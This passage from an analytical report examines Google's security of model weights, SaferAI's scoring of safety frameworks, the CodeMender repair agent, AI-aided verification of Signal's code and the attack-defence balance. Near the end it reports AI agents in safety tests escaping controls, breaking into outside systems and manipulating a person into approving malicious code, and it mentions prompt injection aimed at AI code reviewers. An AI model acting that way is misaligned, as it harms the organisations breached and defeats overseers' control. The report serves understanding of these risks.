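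Google adds that the whole field must adopt level 4. Shah and colleagues explain that this is because, if one developer protects its model and others do not, an attacker can turn to a less secure one. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and one has weak security. Extra protection at the other two would slow their research and do little for public safety, since a thief would target the company with weak security.

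This reasoning fails if one company is ahead. The first developer to automate AI research would, for a time, have the only model worth stealing for that purpose, so its security would matter whatever its competitors did. Google does not say whether it would then apply level 4 even if its competitors did not. If every company waits for the others, they may all be unprepared. The AGI safety paper leaves structural problems of this kind to governance.

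Even level 4 may be too low. By RAND's definitions, it should stop a state agency's routine operations but not its top-priority ones, and a model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

Google's own models do not yet seem to need either of the higher levels. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved.

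### How far companies are from stopping states

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at security level 2 or 3 and argues that keeping out the most capable states requires level 5. Reaching level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment, which companies have little incentive to make. The post therefore favours a partnership between companies and government, though it warns that government involvement has its own risks.

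The five-year estimate is a serious problem for an approach that relies on tests, because a company that waited for a model to reach a threshold before starting work would be years late. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI may arrive by 2030, so they want safeguards that a company can put in place quickly. A five-year programme begun when their paper appeared would finish in the spring of 2030. RAND likewise wrote that, if AI systems improve rapidly, sufficient security will require investments "starting today".

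*Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, made a similar criticism, warning that laboratories were not on track even to have the option of level 5. It gave the example of an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. The speaker chose Google because most people regard it as a leader in security.

That case is good evidence that insiders are a real threat, but the engineer took documents, not weights, so an interface around the weights would not have prevented the theft. RAND has since extended its scale to cover the techniques and know-how behind AI models. This knowledge is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, while a company can keep weights in a few places. But someone who steals only the know-how still needs a great deal of computing power to train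 a model.

Google could reply that its real security is better than its published minimum, and that level 5 protection for today's models would cost too much for the benefit. The first claim is hard to check because publishing detailed defences would help attackers, and the critics' estimates are limited by the same lack of information. The second claim is reasonable if comparable models are easy to obtain elsewhere. The concern about timing would still remain, because work on level 5 would have to start well before a model needed it.

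### SaferAI's assessment of company frameworks

The written promises are easier to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, scores the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

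One of the four parts of the assessment covers how companies treat risks, including how they guard against the theft of weights. The median score on this part was 21%, while a combination of the best existing practices would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore promise much more by adopting practices that already exist.

These scores are weak evidence of how safe the weights are. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a framework contains certain commitments, and they acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A company with excellent security and a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also note that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

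Several of Stelling and colleagues' criticisms nevertheless apply to the text of Google's current framework. They object to thresholds that rest on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and Google uses both words. Their warning about companies that measure their risks against competitors' risks applies to both Google's exception for matching security and its rule on releases. They also complained that companies change their commitments without listing or justifying the changes. Google has done better on this point, since the April 2026 version lists its changes and gives the purpose of level 2+.

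The wording also has legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. Regulators could enforce a firm promise to reach a particular security level. They would have a much harder time proving that Google had broken a rule that lets it decide whether some other level is adequate.

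## Automatic software repair and the balance between attack and defence

Google recommends only moderate security for models that are good at cyberattacks, partly because it expects defenders to use AI too. Flynn is also hopeful about defence. About a year into his job, he told SecurityWeek that AI was both a threat and a benefit to cybersecurity.

### Flynn's view of the threats

Flynn thinks AI is changing how attackers work more than what they want. "Yesterday's threats are still present today", he said in the same interview, naming attacks by elite state hackers, extortion and the theft of intellectual property. He had dealt with all three. The Aurora attackers worked for a state and stole intellectual property, and the Uber intruders demanded money. The interviewer expected attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, while Flynn made the slightly weaker claim that AI "will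 enhance people's ability to conduct cyberattacks".

He also called AI "a big part of the solution", both to the problems it creates and to older ones that traditional security has struggled with. His laboratory was working on tools that find vulnerabilities, tools that fix them automatically, and AI that writes more secure code. He hoped that AI-written code would be more secure than code written by people, but gave no evidence that it already was.

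Many attacks exploit people rather than code. Flynn discussed them with the mathematician Hannah Fry in *Pt.2 Beyond Phishing* (October 2025), the second half of his interview for Google DeepMind's podcast. They talked about what motivates attackers and how to stop social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving an attacker access or information. The defences they covered included passkeys and risk-based authentication.

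A passkey replaces a password with a secret key on the user's device. When the user logs in, the device signs a random message from the website with that key, and the website checks the signature. The device signs only for the genuine site's address, so a convincing fake page collects nothing useful. Risk-based authentication asks for extra proof when a login looks unusual, such as one from a new country. Either measure could have made it harder for the Uber intruders to use the login details they had, but neither helps much if a caller persuades an employee to install malicious software.

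The episode also covered the security and privacy problems of autonomous AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. One well-known problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Passkeys don't prevent this because the agent is already logged in. Another problem is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading or malicious material in the data that a developer uses to train a model.

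### How CodeMender repairs a flaw

In October 2025, Flynn and Raluca Ada Popa announced CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws in software. Google already had AI-based projects for finding flaws, and Flynn and Popa credited two of them, Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz, with finding new zero-days in well-tested software. They expected AI to find more flaws than people could repair on their own.

CodeMender uses Google's Gemini Deep Think models and a set of programming tools. It works in roughly this order:

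1. It looks for the root cause of the flaw, using a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) and a browser for the source code.
2. It writes a patch.
3. It tests the patch. It can analyse the code with and without running it, compare how the old and new versions behave, and bombard the program with unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. It can also use a solver, a program that works out whether any input could meet a given set of conditions.
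4. A second AI component compares the original code with the new code and looks for regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do.
5. If a check fails, CodeMender uses the result to correct the patch.
6. A person reviews any patch that passes, and in 2025 Google's researchers did this before sending it to the software's maintainers.

Finding the root cause matters because a program often crashes somewhere other than where the mistake is. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, meaning the program had gone past the end of a block of memory. The mistake was in how the program handled XML, a text format in which elements can contain other elements. A program reading XML typically keeps a stack, a list of the elements it has opened but not yet closed, and this program managed its stack incorrectly. Adding a check where the program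 crashed might have stopped that crash but left the mistake to cause trouble elsewhere. CodeMender traced the problem to the stack and fixed it by changing only a few lines.

CodeMender can also make existing code safer before anyone finds a particular flaw. Popa and Flynn had it add annotations to parts of libwebp, a widely used image compression library. A compiler turns source code into a runnable program, and the annotations tell it how much memory each part of the code may use. The compiler adds bounds checks, which stop the program before it goes outside that memory.

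Attackers had used a buffer overflow in libwebp as part of an attack on iPhones that required no click from the victim. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw and most other buffer overflows in the annotated code permanently impossible to exploit. The mistakes may remain, and an attacker might still crash the program, but a crash is much less serious than letting the attacker run code on the phone. The approach therefore also protects against flaws of this type that nobody has found, but only in code that CodeMender has annotated.

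### Early results and the 2026 preview

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This is good evidence that it can produce useful patches for large programs. But 72 fixes is only about three a week, and Popa and Flynn did not say how many patches CodeMender attempted, how many the reviewers rejected, or how many later caused problems. Without those figures, readers cannot work out its failure rate or how much of the reviewers' time each successful fix took.

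Google opened CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a service that scans code, confirms that a flaw is real, and writes and tests a fix. To confirm a flaw, CodeMender builds an exploit and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer controls. This should save developers from chasing false alarms, because a working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous. If the exploit fails, that is much weaker evidence that the flaw is harmless, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

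The customer's developers must approve each patch before it enters their code. Google's researchers did the first round of review in 2025, so the preview moves that work to customers. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel's product announcement included praise from Salesforce, Robinhood and Palo Alto Networks. Robinhood's head of security operations said that CodeMender had consistently found critical vulnerabilities that the company's other AI tools missed. The announcement gave no new count of fixes and no measured success rate.

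Preview customers can use CodeMender with Google's generally available models but not with the restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google plans to widen access to that model over time.

### Proving that Signal's code is secure

Testing can miss a flaw because nobody can try every possible input. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof to show that a program always has a stated property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had used AI agents to prove security properties of code from Signal, the encrypted messaging service. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol. Flynn did not sign the announcement, but the work is close to his aim of using AI to make code more secure from the start.

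The researchers first used several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into mathematical statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. Finally, the agents picked out about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. The project took four weeks, according to Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026).

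EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean checks the proof, so nobody has to read it all, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. If those definitions are wrong, even a valid proof may not show that the code is secure.

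The researchers proved properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, so the proof also covers mistakes introduced when the compiler translates the source code. The properties include keeping messages confidential and protecting earlier messages if someone later steals the keys. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also put two old bugs back into test versions and proved that each one broke a security guarantee, which is a useful check that the method doesn't approve faulty versions too.

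The researchers verified only a small test program that uses Signal's code to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. They left out key generation and assumed that the underlying cryptography was sound. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the phone and can read messages on the screen.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of cryptographic code with about 237,000 lines of Lean, roughly 14 for each line of code. Their agents wrote proofs without human help, but experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. That is easier for cryptography, which has precise standards, than for most software.

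### Whether defenders can stay ahead

The offence-defence balance is the question of whether a new technology gives more advantage to attackers or to defenders. Flynn has not published a full argument that AI will favour defenders, but the hopeful case that he and Google make depends on four claims:

1. AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, so defenders need automatic repair.
2. AI can repair flaws safely.
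3. Repairs reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.
4. Defenders get the most capable models before attackers do.

There is strong evidence that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The list marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers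 may have fixed some flaws that the list didn't yet mark as fixed, but the gap is very large.

A rich company can repair flaws on a huge scale. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Microsoft employs engineers and controls its own code, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may struggle even to read all the reports. CodeMender could help these projects most, but at its early rate of 12 fixes a month, clearing Anthropic's 4,866 reports would take more than 30 years. Google was deliberately starting slowly, so the early rate doesn't predict the later one, but automatic repair would have to become much faster to clear a backlog that size.

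There is less evidence that AI can repair flaws safely without close supervision. People reviewed all 72 of CodeMender's fixes and also review the patches in the preview, so the fixes and patches support only the claim that AI can draft good repairs. If the number of flaws keeps rising and a person has to approve every patch, reviewers will become the bottleneck. The Signal project suggests one way to reduce their work, but only for code with a precise specification.

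Attackers can also target AI code review with prompt injection. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that six proposed changes to two cryptocurrency wallets contained code for stealing credentials, along with text urging AI review systems to overlook it. The projects had not accepted the changes, but a company that removed human reviewers to save time would become more vulnerable to such attacks.

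It is hard to tell whether repairs are reaching users in time. Clubic reported that the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If the number of recorded vulnerabilities has doubled, attackers are therefore exploiting about twice as many. The number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited could still rise, because defenders sometimes discover an attack long after it happened. The 1.4% figure also doesn't show how much damage the attacks did or whether a patch was available at the time.

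A patch protects only the people who install it. Publishing one can help attackers for a while, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI can speed up that work. CodeMender's role ends when developers accept the fix. After that, a phone that updates itself may be safe within days, while a hospital may need weeks to test an update before installing it on equipment it cannot easily switch off. Faster repair therefore helps most where updates are automatic.

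Google's restricted releases give some defenders strong models first, but the head start can be short. Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted defenders in late October 2026 and opened it to paying developers and businesses on 10 November, according to *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026). A couple of weeks is long enough to find many flaws but probably too short to repair them and get the patches installed everywhere. After that, vetted defenders keep an advantage only if Google gives them abilities that it withholds from ordinary customers, and only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Volunteers who maintain important software benefit less from early access if they are not among Google's chosen partners.

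On this evidence, AI favours well-funded defenders who control their own software and can update it quickly. It may favour attackers against everyone else, at least until automatic repair catches up with automatic discovery of flaws. Flynn's answer of "both" fits the evidence better than a general claim that defenders will win.

### Hassabis's warning

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, gave a more worrying account in Dublin on 14 October 2026. He called the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He thought current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but said more serious incidents could follow within a year or two if security did not improve.

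*谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that several of these incidents began during safety tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in an internal security test had escaped the controls meant to keep it off the internet. The agent then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached a limited amount of private data. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

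Flynn's list of old threats does not quite cover these cases. He was describing people who use AI to attack more effectively, but these agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack. The incidents don't contradict him, since he gave his interview in 2025, before they happened, and repairing software makes it harder for any intruder to get in. But a company also has to apply the assume-breach principle to its own agents.

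Hassabis wanted the industry to learn from safety practices in biology and nuclear technology, and proposed an international body to set standards for AI. Flynn's work on software repair is narrower, and a single company can start on it now. It still relies on people to approve the patches, and in the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model invented an online identity and tried to manipulate a person into approving malicious code.
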